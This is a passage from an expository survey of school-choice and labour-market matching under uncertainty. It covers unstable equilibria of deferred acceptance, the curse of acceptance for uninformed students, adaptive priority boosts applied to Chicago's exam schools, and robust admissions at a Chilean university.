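Everyone telling the truth is always an equilibrium in these markets, so the stable outcome can always arise in equilibrium. Fernandez and colleagues also find conditions under which it is the only equilibrium outcome.

In one case, all firms rank the workers identically, though that ranking may depend on the state. All the firms still looking then apply to the same worker at the same time. Each worker therefore chooses only once, from all the firms that will ever apply to her, so a false list can only make her choose badly.

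The outcome is also unique if all workers rank the firms identically. In that case, the most popular firm and its favourite worker rank each other first. They must be matched in any equilibrium, because otherwise the worker could put that firm at the top of her list, which would help her in this state and not hurt her in any other. We can remove this pair and repeat the argument, as with a common exam when lists are short.

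With several states, the later steps need an extra condition, because a change that helps a worker in one state might hurt her in another. This condition requires that if a worker prefers a firm to her stable partner in one state, then in every state that firm belongs to a pair we set aside earlier. A common ranking of the firms guarantees this. In the three-worker example, no firm and worker rank each other first, so the argument cannot start.

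### Adding one firm and one worker

These guarantees are easily lost. Fernandez and colleagues start with any market that has known preferences and equal numbers of firms and workers, at least two of each, and that can be solved by pairing off partners who rank each other first. They prove that adding one firm, one worker and a second possible state is enough to create an unstable equilibrium. Their construction works for any probabilities of the two states, and at most three workers have to misreport.

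A new firm and a new worker can affect almost everyone. Suppose there are n firms and n workers, and the stable assignment gives worker i to firm i. Firm i's second choice is worker i + 1, who prefers firm i to firm i + 1. When the newcomers arrive, worker n and the new worker both leave the new firm off their lists. The new firm applies to worker 1, who drops firm 1 for it. Firm 1 then applies to worker 2, who drops firm 2, and so on. With 100 workers, the average worker gets a job about 50 places higher on her list. The two workers who started the chain are both taking a chance on firm n − 1, which hires one of them in state 1 and the other in state 2.

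Even markets in which both sides have common rankings are vulnerable. If k firms and k workers join such a market with n of each, there can be an equilibrium in which n − k − 1 of the original workers get a firm k places higher than in the stable assignment. For example, adding 20 firms and 20 workers to a market with 1,000 of each could move 979 workers up by 20 places. As n grows, the newcomers' share of the market can therefore approach zero while the share of workers they affect approaches one.

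These constructions show that unstable equilibria can arise, but not how often they do. They require carefully chosen preferences, and the workers have to coordinate on an unstable equilibrium when a truthful one is available. Still, they are a good reason to be cautious about estimates that assume stability. In all three unstable equilibria of the example, the submitted lists have a single stable assignment, so a researcher who saw only the lists would find nothing wrong.

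### Why large school districts are different

This is consistent with the finding of Artemov and colleagues that large markets converge to the stable assignment. In their model, only applicants choose what to report, and a true list always gets an applicant the best school she could have had. A worker who receives applications has no such guarantee, and worker 1's best response includes giving up an available job at firm 1 in state 2.

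The two models also differ in how the market grows. Artemov and colleagues add seats at a fixed number of schools, whereas Fernandez and colleagues add firms with one position each. In the latter model, one worker's refusal can therefore start a chain that runs through the whole market.

Their assumptions about uncertainty are nearly opposite. Full support ensures that some applicants will stop a rejection chain, whereas the chain of 100 workers continues only because each worker has exactly the preferences needed to pass it on. The workers' market has only two possible states, and because the state is common to the whole market, the uncertainty does not average out as the market grows.

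Artemov and colleagues also assume that everyone is truthful at least occasionally, which would eliminate the equilibrium in the tables above. If just one of workers 1 and 3 is truthful, worker 2 gets firm 2 in both states. If she left firm 2 off her list, she would get firm 1 in one state and firm 3 in the other, which is worth 3 on average instead of 2. She is no worse off with this change when both of the others leave out firm 1, so she should make it. But then worker 1 does better to be truthful, since her true list now gets her firm 2 in state 1 and firm 1 in state 2. This calculation covers only one of the example's equilibria, so it does not show that occasional truthfulness eliminates such equilibria in general.

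A district with large schools and priorities fixed by law or exams is much closer to the model of Artemov and colleagues. A clearinghouse for small hospital departments that rank their own applicants is closer to the other model.

### When only the possible profiles matter

When employers have several positions, truth-telling may not be an equilibrium at all. Ehlers and Massó (2018), in *Robust Design in Monotonic Matching Markets*, study markets where firms always prefer to fill more of their positions with acceptable workers. For example, a hospital with a vacancy may be unable to offer a full service. Because clearinghouses collect only rankings, Ehlers and Massó require truth-telling to maximize a firm's expected payoff for every set of values consistent with its ranking and its dislike of vacancies.

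Ehlers and Massó's main theorem concerns DA with firms applying. Truth-telling is a Bayesian equilibrium in this sense if and only if it is a Nash equilibrium at every profile with positive probability under the common prior (the prior's support). Bayesian incentives are thus equivalent to ex post incentives on the support, so if truth-telling is an equilibrium under one prior, it is also an equilibrium under any other beliefs with the same support. Bergemann and Morris reached a similar conclusion, but they had to consider all type spaces and assumed that types can occur in every combination. Ehlers and Massó do not need that assumption.

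The proof shows how a firm can misreport without taking a risk. Suppose the firm could gain by misreporting at one possible profile. Ehlers and Massó find a target, such as filling every position from among its best few candidates, and a false list that reaches this target at that profile. The false list also reaches the target at every other profile where the true list would. It therefore raises the firm's chance of reaching the target even if that first profile is very unlikely, and a firm that cares mainly about the target will use it.

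When workers apply to firms, a safe misreport may not exist. In one example, a firm with two positions ranks four workers 1-2-3-4 at both possible profiles, but the rankings of some other firms and workers differ between the two.

| Rule | Firm's list | Hires at profile 1 | Hires at profile 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either | 1-2-3-4 (the truth) | 3 and 4 | 1 and 3 |
| Workers apply | 1-2-4 | 1 and 4 | 1 only |
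| Firms apply | 1-2-4-3 | 1 and 4 | 1 and 3 |

At profile 1, the firm gains if it avoids hiring worker 3, who would then displace worker 1 from another firm. When workers apply, worker 3 applies to the firm immediately, and the firm can avoid hiring him only by declaring him unacceptable, which leaves a position empty at profile 2. When firms apply, the firm can rank him last, so that it applies to him only if nobody else will come.

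When workers apply, the firm's best strategy can depend on the probability of profile 1. If that probability is below 1/2, truth-telling is best whatever the firm's exact values. If it is above 1/2, a firm that places little value on anything except a pair that includes worker 1 would leave worker 3 off its list. When firms apply, putting worker 3 last is better than truth-telling if profile 1 has any positive probability.

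Ehlers and Massó conclude that DA is more robust when firms apply, meaning that whether firms are truthful does not depend on exact beliefs. This does not mean that firms are truthful more often. In their own example, truth-telling is an equilibrium only when workers apply. By the same reasoning, a district where students apply to schools that choose their own rankings may need to know how likely the schools think each profile is, as well as which profiles they consider possible.

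Ehlers and Massó also prove that truth-telling can be an equilibrium of a stable rule only if every possible profile has a single stable assignment. The markets of Fernandez and colleagues meet this condition, and truth-telling is an equilibrium in them. But these markets also have other equilibria, which produce the unstable outcomes.

### The curse of acceptance

Uncertainty does more damage when people do not know their own preferences. Arnosti, Immorlica and Lucier (2015), in *The (Non)-Existence of Stable Mechanisms in Incomplete Information Environments*, consider people who can sign binding contracts before the clearinghouse runs. If people are unsure only of others' preferences, every rule leaves some groups with a reason to sign. If they are also unsure of their own, every rule gives even a single pair a reason to sign.

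In school choice, parents may agree that quality matters but differ in how much they know about it. Kloosterman and Troyan (2020), in *School choice with asymmetric information*, give an example with four students and four schools, A to D, with one seat each. All four students have the same preferences, and the 24 possible rankings of the schools are equally likely. Students 1, 2 and 3 know the true ranking, but student 4 knows nothing about it. The priorities are:

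| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Third | 3 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Lowest | 4 | 4 | 2 | 3 |

Under student-proposing DA, the informed students truthfully list the schools from best to worst and compete for the top three. Student 4 can take one of those seats only if student 2 is at C or student 3 is at D, which happens in two of the 24 states. She gets the worst school in 23 states and the third-best in one, whatever list she submits. A school picked at random for her would be the worst in only a quarter of cases.

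Kloosterman and Troyan call this the curse of acceptance, by analogy with the winner's curse in auctions. Informed students take the good schools, so an uninformed student should lower her opinion of a school that admits her. Student 4 does badly partly because of low priority, but in their larger model, too, an uninformed student without a guaranteed place does worse than average.

The outcome is also unstable, using a definition of stability adapted to students who do not know their preferences. An uninformed student has a reason to challenge her assignment if she expects to gain in the states where the challenge would succeed. Suppose student 4 lists C above D and gets C. She could claim D only if student 3 were there, which happens only when the true ranking is B-A-D-C. In that state D is better than C, so she should always try. If she lists D above C, she should claim C for the same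 reason.

What students can observe also matters for stability. Kloosterman and Troyan assume that each student sees only her own assignment. *Incomplete Information and Matching of Likes* (2025) describes a 2010 result by Chakraborty and colleagues for colleges that receive imperfect signals about students. In that setting, there is generally no stable rule if everyone can see the whole assignment.

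DA remains strategy-proof for informed students, but an uninformed student has no known ranking to report, and her best list can be very hard to find. In another example, two other students swap places in school D's priority order. Student 4's own priorities do not change, yet she now has to list A above B instead of B above A.

In 2004, over 5,000 New York students appealed against their DA assignments, including 300 who had received their stated first choice. Some of those 300 students' families may not have known what they wanted when they applied, although their circumstances could also have changed afterwards.

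Kloosterman and Troyan construct a rule that works out the true ranking from the informed students' lists and then ignores those of the uninformed students. They show that the rule is stable but do not recommend it. It requires the designer to know how students' preferences are related. If student 4's list reflects her true preferences, the rule could override them and prevent a swap that both students wanted and nobody else had a right to object to.

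### Does more information help?

Better information is the obvious remedy, and the assignment rule affects how much families seek. *Priority Transparency, Admission Chances, and Information Acquisition in School Choice* (2026) summarizes work by Chen and He, who show that IA gives students a reason to learn how strongly they feel about each school and what others want. In their experiments, students paid significantly more for information under IA than under DA and tended to search too much under both.

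More information does not always help applicants, even if everyone gets it. *Matching Under Preference Uncertainty* (Ho, 2025) studies applicants who learn about programmes after receiving offers, as graduate students do on visit days. Better information changes which offers they accept, and this changes the cutoffs. In one example, every applicant learns at least as much as before and none ends up better off. An applicant who learns strictly more can end up strictly worse off, because she chooses better among her offers but receives fewer of them.

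### Guaranteed places

Kloosterman and Troyan propose changing the priorities instead. A school is secure for a student if it has enough seats for her and everyone with higher priority there. If she lists it first, she is certain to get in.

When every student has a secure school, DA has a simple equilibrium in which informed students are truthful and uninformed students put their secure school first. To see why this is optimal for an uninformed student, suppose there are M schools and all rankings are equally likely. If her list gets her the kth-best school in some state, the same list gets her something worse than kth-best when a different school is kth-best and the better schools stay the same. She therefore cannot get one of the k best schools in more than k/M of the states. Her secure school reaches this limit for every k because it is equally likely to hold any position in the ranking.

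The outcome is also stable. If another school would accept her when it is better than her secure school, it would also accept her if the two schools swapped positions, because it would then be less popular. The two cases are equally likely, so she cannot expect to gain by asking it to accept her.

Kloosterman and Troyan extend these results to a large market in which tastes differ but better schools are more popular on average. They find that without secure schools, uninformed students would be better off if the district abolished choice and assigned them to schools. Suppose, for illustration, that there are two equally large schools, everyone prefers the better one, half of the students know which it is, and each school has a separate lottery. Uninformed students put the school where they have the better lottery number first. About 59% of informed students then get into the better school,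 compared with 41% of uninformed students. If the district assigned students without choice, 50% of each group would get in.

With secure schools, both groups would again get 50% in this illustration, so choice would neither harm uninformed students nor help informed ones. In the general model, where tastes differ, informed students gain from choice because they can trade places, and uninformed students do no worse than under simple assignment.

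The protection depends on the quality of the secure school. The proofs assume that an uninformed student has no reason to think any school better than another, and that each school is the secure school of an equal share of informed and uninformed students. Kloosterman and Troyan warn against making every family's neighbourhood school its secure school, because this would violate the second assumption if less informed families live near worse schools. They are more hopeful about a scheme like Boston's, which sorts schools into quality tiers and offers each family a menu with some nearby schools from each tier.

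## Choosing an admission rule that works for every possible student population

Guaranteed places change schools' priorities to protect uninformed families. Districts also adjust priorities to influence the mix of students at a school, usually by setting a quota for a group or giving its members extra points. They must publish the rule before they know how well each group will score that year. The designer's set now consists of distributions of types, where a type includes a student's scores and group.

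*Adaptive Priority Mechanisms* (Çelebi and Flynn, 2025) proposes giving students extra points that shrink as a school admits more students from the same group. The details below come from the April 2024 draft, which works through a case with one school and two groups.

### One school, two possible years

Suppose the school has 500 seats and 1,000 applicants, half of them from a minority group. Minority students' scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100. Majority students all have the same score, which is equally likely to be 60 or 80 in any given year. The school values both a high total score and diversity. It considers the first minority student it admits worth 80 points more than her score, and this extra value falls by 0.2 points with each additional minority student.

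If the school admits the top x minority students, the last of them has a score of 100 − x/5 and an extra value of 80 − 0.2x. Admitting her instead of a majority student with score ω changes the school's payoff by

180 − 0.4x − ω.

The school should stop when this reaches zero, which happens at 300 minority students when ω is 60 and at 250 when ω is 80. The table compares these numbers with those from simpler rules, using the quota and the fixed boost that work best for these probabilities.

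| Minority students admitted | Majority score is 60 | Majority score is 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Scores only | 200 | 100 |
| Quota of 275 | 275 | 275 |
| Fixed boost of 25 points | 325 | 225 |
| Adaptive boost | 300 | 250 |

The 275th minority student has a score of 45 and an extra value of 25, so she is worth 70 to the school in either year. The majority student who would otherwise have her seat is worth 60 in one year and 80 in the other. The quota therefore admits too few minority students in the first case and too many in the second. A fixed boost makes the opposite mistake, because it keeps adding 25 points however many minority students the school has already admitted.

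The adaptive rule gives each minority student a boost equal to her extra value. To apply it, the school counts how many members of her group outscore her. A student with 50 points has 250 minority students ahead of her, so her boost is 80 − 0.2 × 250 = 30 and her adjusted score is 80. The school then admits the 500 applicants with the highest adjusted scores.

In this example, the quota and the fixed boost each miss the best number by 25 students. The school therefore loses a modest 125 points in total, or a quarter of a point per seat.

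### Why the school does not need a forecast

The same reasoning works for any number of groups. Suppose the school's payoff is the total score of its students plus a term u_m(x_m) for each group m, where x_m is the number it admits from that group. Each u_m is concave, meaning that an extra student from the group adds less when the group is already well represented. If s_m is the lowest score admitted from group m, the best assignment must satisfy

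s_m + u_m′(x_m) = s_n + u_n′(x_n)

for any two groups from which the school admits some applicants but not all. Otherwise it could gain by swapping a student from one group for a student from the other. The right boost is therefore u_m′(x_m), the marginal value of diversity. Both terms on each side fall as the school admits more of the group, so only one assignment satisfies the condition. If the school values a score s at h(s) instead of s, the adjusted score becomes h⁻¹(h(s) + u_m′(x_m)).

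This rule picks the best assignment for every possible distribution of scores and groups, so it also has the highest possible average payoff, whatever probabilities the school attaches to those distributions. The best quota and the best fixed boost, however, depend on those probabilities. If a majority score of 60 had probability 0.9 in the example, the best quota would be 295 and the best boost 21 points, but the adaptive schedule would stay the same.

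Çelebi and Flynn also prove that any other rule with this property must produce essentially the same assignments. Their designer allows for every distribution of scores and groups that has a density, which rules out large clusters of students with identical scores. The uniqueness result depends on this wide range of distributions. In the two-year example, any falling schedule that gives 20 points at 300 students and 30 points at 250 would be just as good, because the school never faces a year in which the rest of the schedule matters. Wider uncertainty eliminates such schedules, much as it eliminates fragile best responses.

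Only the assignment is unique. Adding ten points to every group's boost would change the published rule but not who gets in.

The result depends on the school valuing scores and diversity separately. If the value of admitting another minority student depended on how well the rest of the class had scored, the best rule would have to refer explicitly to that year's distribution.

### When a quota or a fixed boost is enough

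Çelebi and Flynn derive a formula for choosing between the two simpler rules. Let the number of applicants be 1 and scores run from 0 to 1. A share κ of applicants are minority students, and the school values its total score plus γ(x − βx²/2), where x is the number of minority students it admits. The best fixed boost beats the best quota by

(κ/2)(1 − κγβ) × Var(ω).

The parameter β measures what Çelebi and Flynn call risk aversion over diversity. When β is high, the school dislikes years with few minority students much more than it likes years with many. A quota prevents this variation, while a fixed boost allows it in order to admit more minority students in the years when they score relatively well. In the example, κ = 0.5, γ = 0.8 and β = 2.5, so κγβ = 1 and the two rules tie. More uncertainty about ω makes the choice matter more but never changes which rule is better.

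Each rule is fully optimal only in an extreme case. Çelebi and Flynn show that a fixed boost is best in every possible state if and only if the school is risk-neutral over diversity, meaning that each extra student from a group always adds the same benefit. Otherwise, there are two states in which the school should rank the same two students in opposite orders, because one student's group is better represented in the second state, but a fixed boost ranks them the same way in both.

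A quota is best in every state only if the school has a target for each group, would give up any gain in scores to meet it, and gets nothing from exceeding it. The school must also fill the reserved seats first. If it fills the open seats first, minority students who win those seats do not count towards the quota, so the total number of minority students admitted again varies with scores.

This order is easy to overlook and can have large effects. A quota with four groups and some open seats has 120 possible orders, and Çelebi and Flynn cite a finding that changing the order in Chicago while keeping quota sizes the same affected the assignments of 15% of students. Fixed boosts can also cause problems. Vietnam's universities add points for disadvantaged students, and when one year's exams were unexpectedly easy, some top-scoring students did not get into their chosen university.

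Adaptive boosts have an advantage only because the school is uncertain about the distribution of scores. If it knew the distribution in advance, it could choose a quota or a fixed boost that was exactly right.

### Adaptive boosts inside deferred acceptance

With several schools, each can use its own boosts to decide which applicants to hold under DA. A school never has reason to reverse a rejection as more students apply. A student's boost depends on how many applicants from her group outscore her, and that number can only grow, while the adjusted score she needs can only rise. Truthful listing therefore remains a dominant strategy for students.

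Stability needs a new definition, because a school's ranking of two students now depends on whom else it admits. Çelebi and Flynn call an assignment stable if it meets these conditions:

- No student misses a school she prefers to her own while that school admits a lower-scoring member of her group.
- No school could gain by swapping some of its students for an equally large set who would rather be there.
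- Every school is full.

They prove that a market with a continuum of students and full support over scores, groups and preferences has exactly one stable assignment, and that DA with the optimal boosts produces it. Each school has a separate cutoff for each group. Given the other schools' cutoffs, many combinations of cutoffs would fill a school, but the optimal boosts select the only one at which the school couldn't gain by swapping students. When other schools raise their cutoffs, more students want a given school and its cutoffs rise too, so there must be a highest and a lowest set of stable cutoffs. If the two sets differed, full support implies that the higher one would shut out some students who had places under the lower one. But the schools fill the same number of seats under both, so the two sets must be the same.

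In a finite market there may be several, and DA again produces the one that students like best.

The unique stable assignment is not generally the best for the schools as a group. When all schools value scores in the same way, Çelebi and Flynn can maximize the schools' total payoff by combining district-wide boosts with quotas for individual schools, but the resulting assignment need not be stable.

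### An exercise with Chicago's exam schools

Chicago's selective high schools rank applicants by a score out of 900, based on an entrance exam, earlier tests and grades. The district also divides the city's census tracts into four tiers, from most disadvantaged (tier 1) to most advantaged (tier 4). Between 2013 and 2017, it first filled 30% of seats by score, then filled the remaining seats, with 17.5% of the total reserved for each tier. Çelebi and Flynn study the most selective of these schools, Walter Payton. The table shows how much its cutoffs varied over the five years.

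| | Lowest cutoff | Highest cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 | 769 (in 2016) | 838 (in 2014) |
| Tier 2 | 826 (in 2016) | 846 (in 2017) |
| Tier 3 | 853 (in 2016) | 883 (in 2014) |
| Tier 4 | 890 (in 2016) | 896 (in 2014) |

The tier 1 cutoff moved by as much as 69 points, while the tier 4 cutoff moved by only 6. A district that set fixed reserves in advance could not have known how much they would lower the scores of admitted students.

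To calculate the best boosts, Çelebi and Flynn need to know how Chicago trades scores against diversity. They assume that its payoff is the average score plus

β × Σ_t |x_t − 0.25|^γ,

where x_t is the share of students from tier t. They then infer β and γ from the policy itself. If reserves of 17.5% were the best available, shifting seats from one tier's reserve to another's should not have raised the expected payoff. With four tiers, this gives six conditions, one for each pair. Çelebi and Flynn treat the five years' distributions as equally likely and choose the parameters that come closest to satisfying all six, which are β = −209.5 and γ = 2.11.

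The resulting schedule is the same for every tier. A student gets 128 extra points when her tier makes up 10% of those admitted, 74 points at 25% and none at 45%. Disadvantaged students therefore gain only to the extent that their tier has lower scores. Çelebi and Flynn think this might make the policy easier to defend in public.

Under the estimated preferences, adaptive boosts raise the average payoff from 874.8 to 876.9. Chicago's actual policy lost 5.6 points because it did not admit equal numbers from each tier, so the gain of 2.1 points equals 37.5% of that loss. The gain is also 2.3 times the estimated gain from a 2012 reform that raised each reserve from 15% to 17.5%.

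Despite that equivalence, the adaptive rule would admit fewer students from tiers 1 and 4 than Chicago did, and more from tier 3. Much of the gain comes from admitting more students from a tier in the years when its students score well.

The percentage also depends heavily on the assumed preferences.

| Assumption | Gain as a share of the diversity loss |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 37.5% |
| Chicago chose one reserve size for all tiers (smallest gain found) | 26.2% |
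| Only underrepresentation matters | 9.7% |
| Under- and overrepresentation have different weights | 8.7% |

All these estimates assume that Chicago chose the best reserves for its goals. If 17.5% was a political compromise, the parameters reflect that compromise rather than Chicago's own preferences. Chicago also adopted the tiers partly to increase racial diversity, which the assumed payoff leaves out. The theory implies that Chicago could have done better, because for any preferences it covers, a rule that fills open seats first is suboptimal in some states. But the size of the possible improvement can't be determined from the theory, and 8.7% seems as defensible as 37.5%.

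A district might prefer not to commit to one estimate of what diversity is worth. Echenique, Mekonnen and Yenmez (2026), in *Diversity as Majorization*, require only a target composition. They call one group more diverse than another if the second can be turned into the first by replacing members of overrepresented types with members of underrepresented ones. For example, if a school has nine places and a target of three students from each of three income groups, a class with 2 low-, 3 middle- and 4 high-income students is more diverse than one with 1, 4 and 4. If only one low-income student applies, 1, 4 and 4 is the most diverse class the school can admit.

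Echenique and colleagues calculate reserves and quotas from the actual pool of applicants. The resulting rule is optimal for every diversity index in a broad class, and among the most diverse groups it selects the one with the highest scores. The school does not have to quantify diversity, but it must always prioritize diversity over scores. A school that would accept a slightly less balanced class for much better scores still needs an estimate like Çelebi and Flynn's.

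### The same assignment under every prior

Adaptive boosts take scores as given, but students can sometimes choose how much a school learns about them, for instance by deciding which exams to take. *Robust Information Acquisition Design* (Gao and Luo, 2023, revised January 2026) studies a district that announces its rule before students make this choice. Neither the district nor the students know the students' ability for certain. The district interprets results using its prior, which may reflect a student's address or her parents' occupation, so two equally able students might end up in different schools.

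Gao and Luo's set of possibilities consists of every prior that gives positive probability to each of a fixed list of abilities. They look for rules under which a student's ability leads to the same school, or the same lottery over schools, whatever the prior. Let p(t) be the school for a student of ability t and u(a, t) her payoff from school a. The rule passes if, for every belief μ about her ability,

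Σ_t μ(t) u(p(t), t) ≥ min_a Σ_t μ(t) u(a, t).

The left side is her expected payoff if a test reveals her ability exactly. The right side is what she gets if she reveals nothing beyond μ and the district responds by assigning her to the school that is worst for her on average.

Suppose a student is either musical or academic, and the matching school is worth 1 to her and the other school 0. A badly designed rule sends a musical student to the music school with probability 0.2 and an academic student there with probability 0.4. If the prior probability that she is musical is 0.2, taking an informative test is worth 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.52 to her. Hiding her ability is worth 0.2, because the district would send her to the music school, which matches her with probability 0.2. If the prior is 0.5, the test is worth 0.4 and hiding is worth 0.5, so she hides and the rule no longer works.

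Gao and Luo show that, with two schools, a rule works under every prior exactly when students who prefer a school are at least as likely to get it as students who prefer the other one. The rule in the example fails because it makes students who prefer a school less likely to get it than students who don't.

In the school choice application, each school has one seat and ranks students by ability. Student-proposing deferred acceptance (DA) is stable and passes the test for all preferences. The proof uses Gonczarowski and colleagues' menu argument. The school left over when the market runs without a student is on her menu whatever her ability, and DA gives her a school she likes at least as much. The district can therefore deter her from hiding her ability by threatening to assign her to the leftover school.

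Gao and Luo's introduction describes this version of DA as the only stable rule that works under every prior, but the theorem proves less. It excludes only stable rules that differ from this version in every case with more than one stable assignment, such as DA with schools applying. A rule that differs in only some of those cases might also work under every prior. The model also assumes that tests are free and that a student can choose one that reveals her ability perfectly, which is a strong assumption for an entrance exam.

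### Admissions that survive every later ranking

Some universities have to choose students before the relevant scores exist. *Robust Admission Via Two-Stage Stable Matching Under Ranking Uncertainty* (Angulo, Giddings and Marshall, February 2026) describes a preparatory programme at the Pontificia Universidad Católica de Chile for students from technical secondary schools. Applicants list three degree programmes. At the end of the first year, in order of academic performance, each student takes a place in the highest programme on her list that still has room.

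The university wants to guarantee every student one of her three choices. The set of possibilities is every ranking of the admitted students, with no probabilities attached, and the criterion is that no ranking may leave anyone without a place. Having enough places overall does not ensure this. Suppose medicine and nursing have one place each, one student lists only medicine, and another lists medicine and then nursing. Both get places if the first student ranks higher, but she gets nothing if she ranks lower. (The paper's own five-student example does not show the problem, because it has five places and every student lists every programme.)

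The university considers applicants in order of their admission ranking. For each one, a computer searches for a future ranking that would leave someone without a place if she joined those already admitted. The university rejects her if the computer finds such a ranking and admits her otherwise. If some students decline their offers, the others are still guaranteed places, since removing students never creates a conflict among the rest.

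In 2026 there were 248 finalists for 125 places, and the degree programmes had 305 places they could move into. If the university had admitted the top 125, an unlucky ranking could have left up to 28 of them without any of their choices. The procedure prevents this, but the first applicant it rejected was ranked 61st, while it accepted others ranked as low as 248th. In total, 113 students enrolled.

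Checking every ranking is also slow. The full calculation took 6 minutes for the 2024 applicants, 802 for 2025 and 217 for 2026, and the university has to repeat it within a few days as students decline offers. Asking for a fourth choice would not help much. In a test on the top 230 applicants of 2026, the extra choice left the number admitted at 129 and raised the computing time from 24 minutes to more than 21 hours. Adding 30 places in the most crowded programmes raised the number admitted to 142.

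The programme gave 92% of its 2024 cohort and 95% of its 2025 cohort their first choice. In both cohorts, 93% of students stayed beyond the first year, compared with about 40% in similar Chilean programmes. However, the programme is new and selects its students differently, so it is unclear how much the admission procedure contributed. The original guarantee also no longer strictly applied to the 2025 cohort, because the university let these students change their choices without losing their place in the ranking, and 19% changed their first choice.

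Angulo and colleagues treat the lists as given, but the procedure gives applicants a reason to misreport. In the example with medicine and nursing, suppose the student who lists only medicine has the lower admission ranking. The university rejects her, but it would admit her if she listed nursing instead. If she can change her choices later, she has even less reason to be honest when she applies.

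### What it costs to guard against every case

Çelebi and Flynn's school loses nothing by guarding against every possible distribution, because its rule responds to the scores once it sees them. The best rule for the worst case is also the best on average. The Chilean university must commit to a rule before it sees the first-year ranking, so each ranking it guards against can force it to reject someone. Gao and Luo's district can respond to test results, but it has to give up any rule that works only under some priors, even if it knows which prior is correct.

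Data are therefore much more useful to the Chilean university. The figure of 28 is a worst case, and the first-year ranking that produces it may almost never occur. The university had no past results when the programme began in 2024, so caution was reasonable. As it collects results, it could estimate how likely each conflict is and decide whether a small risk of disappointing one student justifies rejecting another for certain. Angulo and colleagues suggest limiting the set of rankings that the procedure guards against. The limit would be hard to choose, because a student left without a place may lose a year of study and three small cohorts provide little evidence about rare outcomes.

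In *Knowledge-Based Mechanisms*, Zhang and Zhou study a designer who has good data on some things and none on others. She uses probabilities where she has them and assumes the worst about the rest. In one example, a government knows from income and employment records how many people need housing and health care, but not how they would trade one for the other. Zhang and Zhou show that the government should allocate the two separately, which makes the unknown trade-offs irrelevant. They also give general conditions under which the best rule ignores whatever the designer has no data on.

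Similarly, a school district has detailed records of scores but much weaker evidence about how families weigh a school's quality against its distance from home. But Zhang and Zhou assume that the government ignores citizens' unknown trade-offs when it judges an outcome, whereas a district that offers school choice presumably wants families to get what they value.
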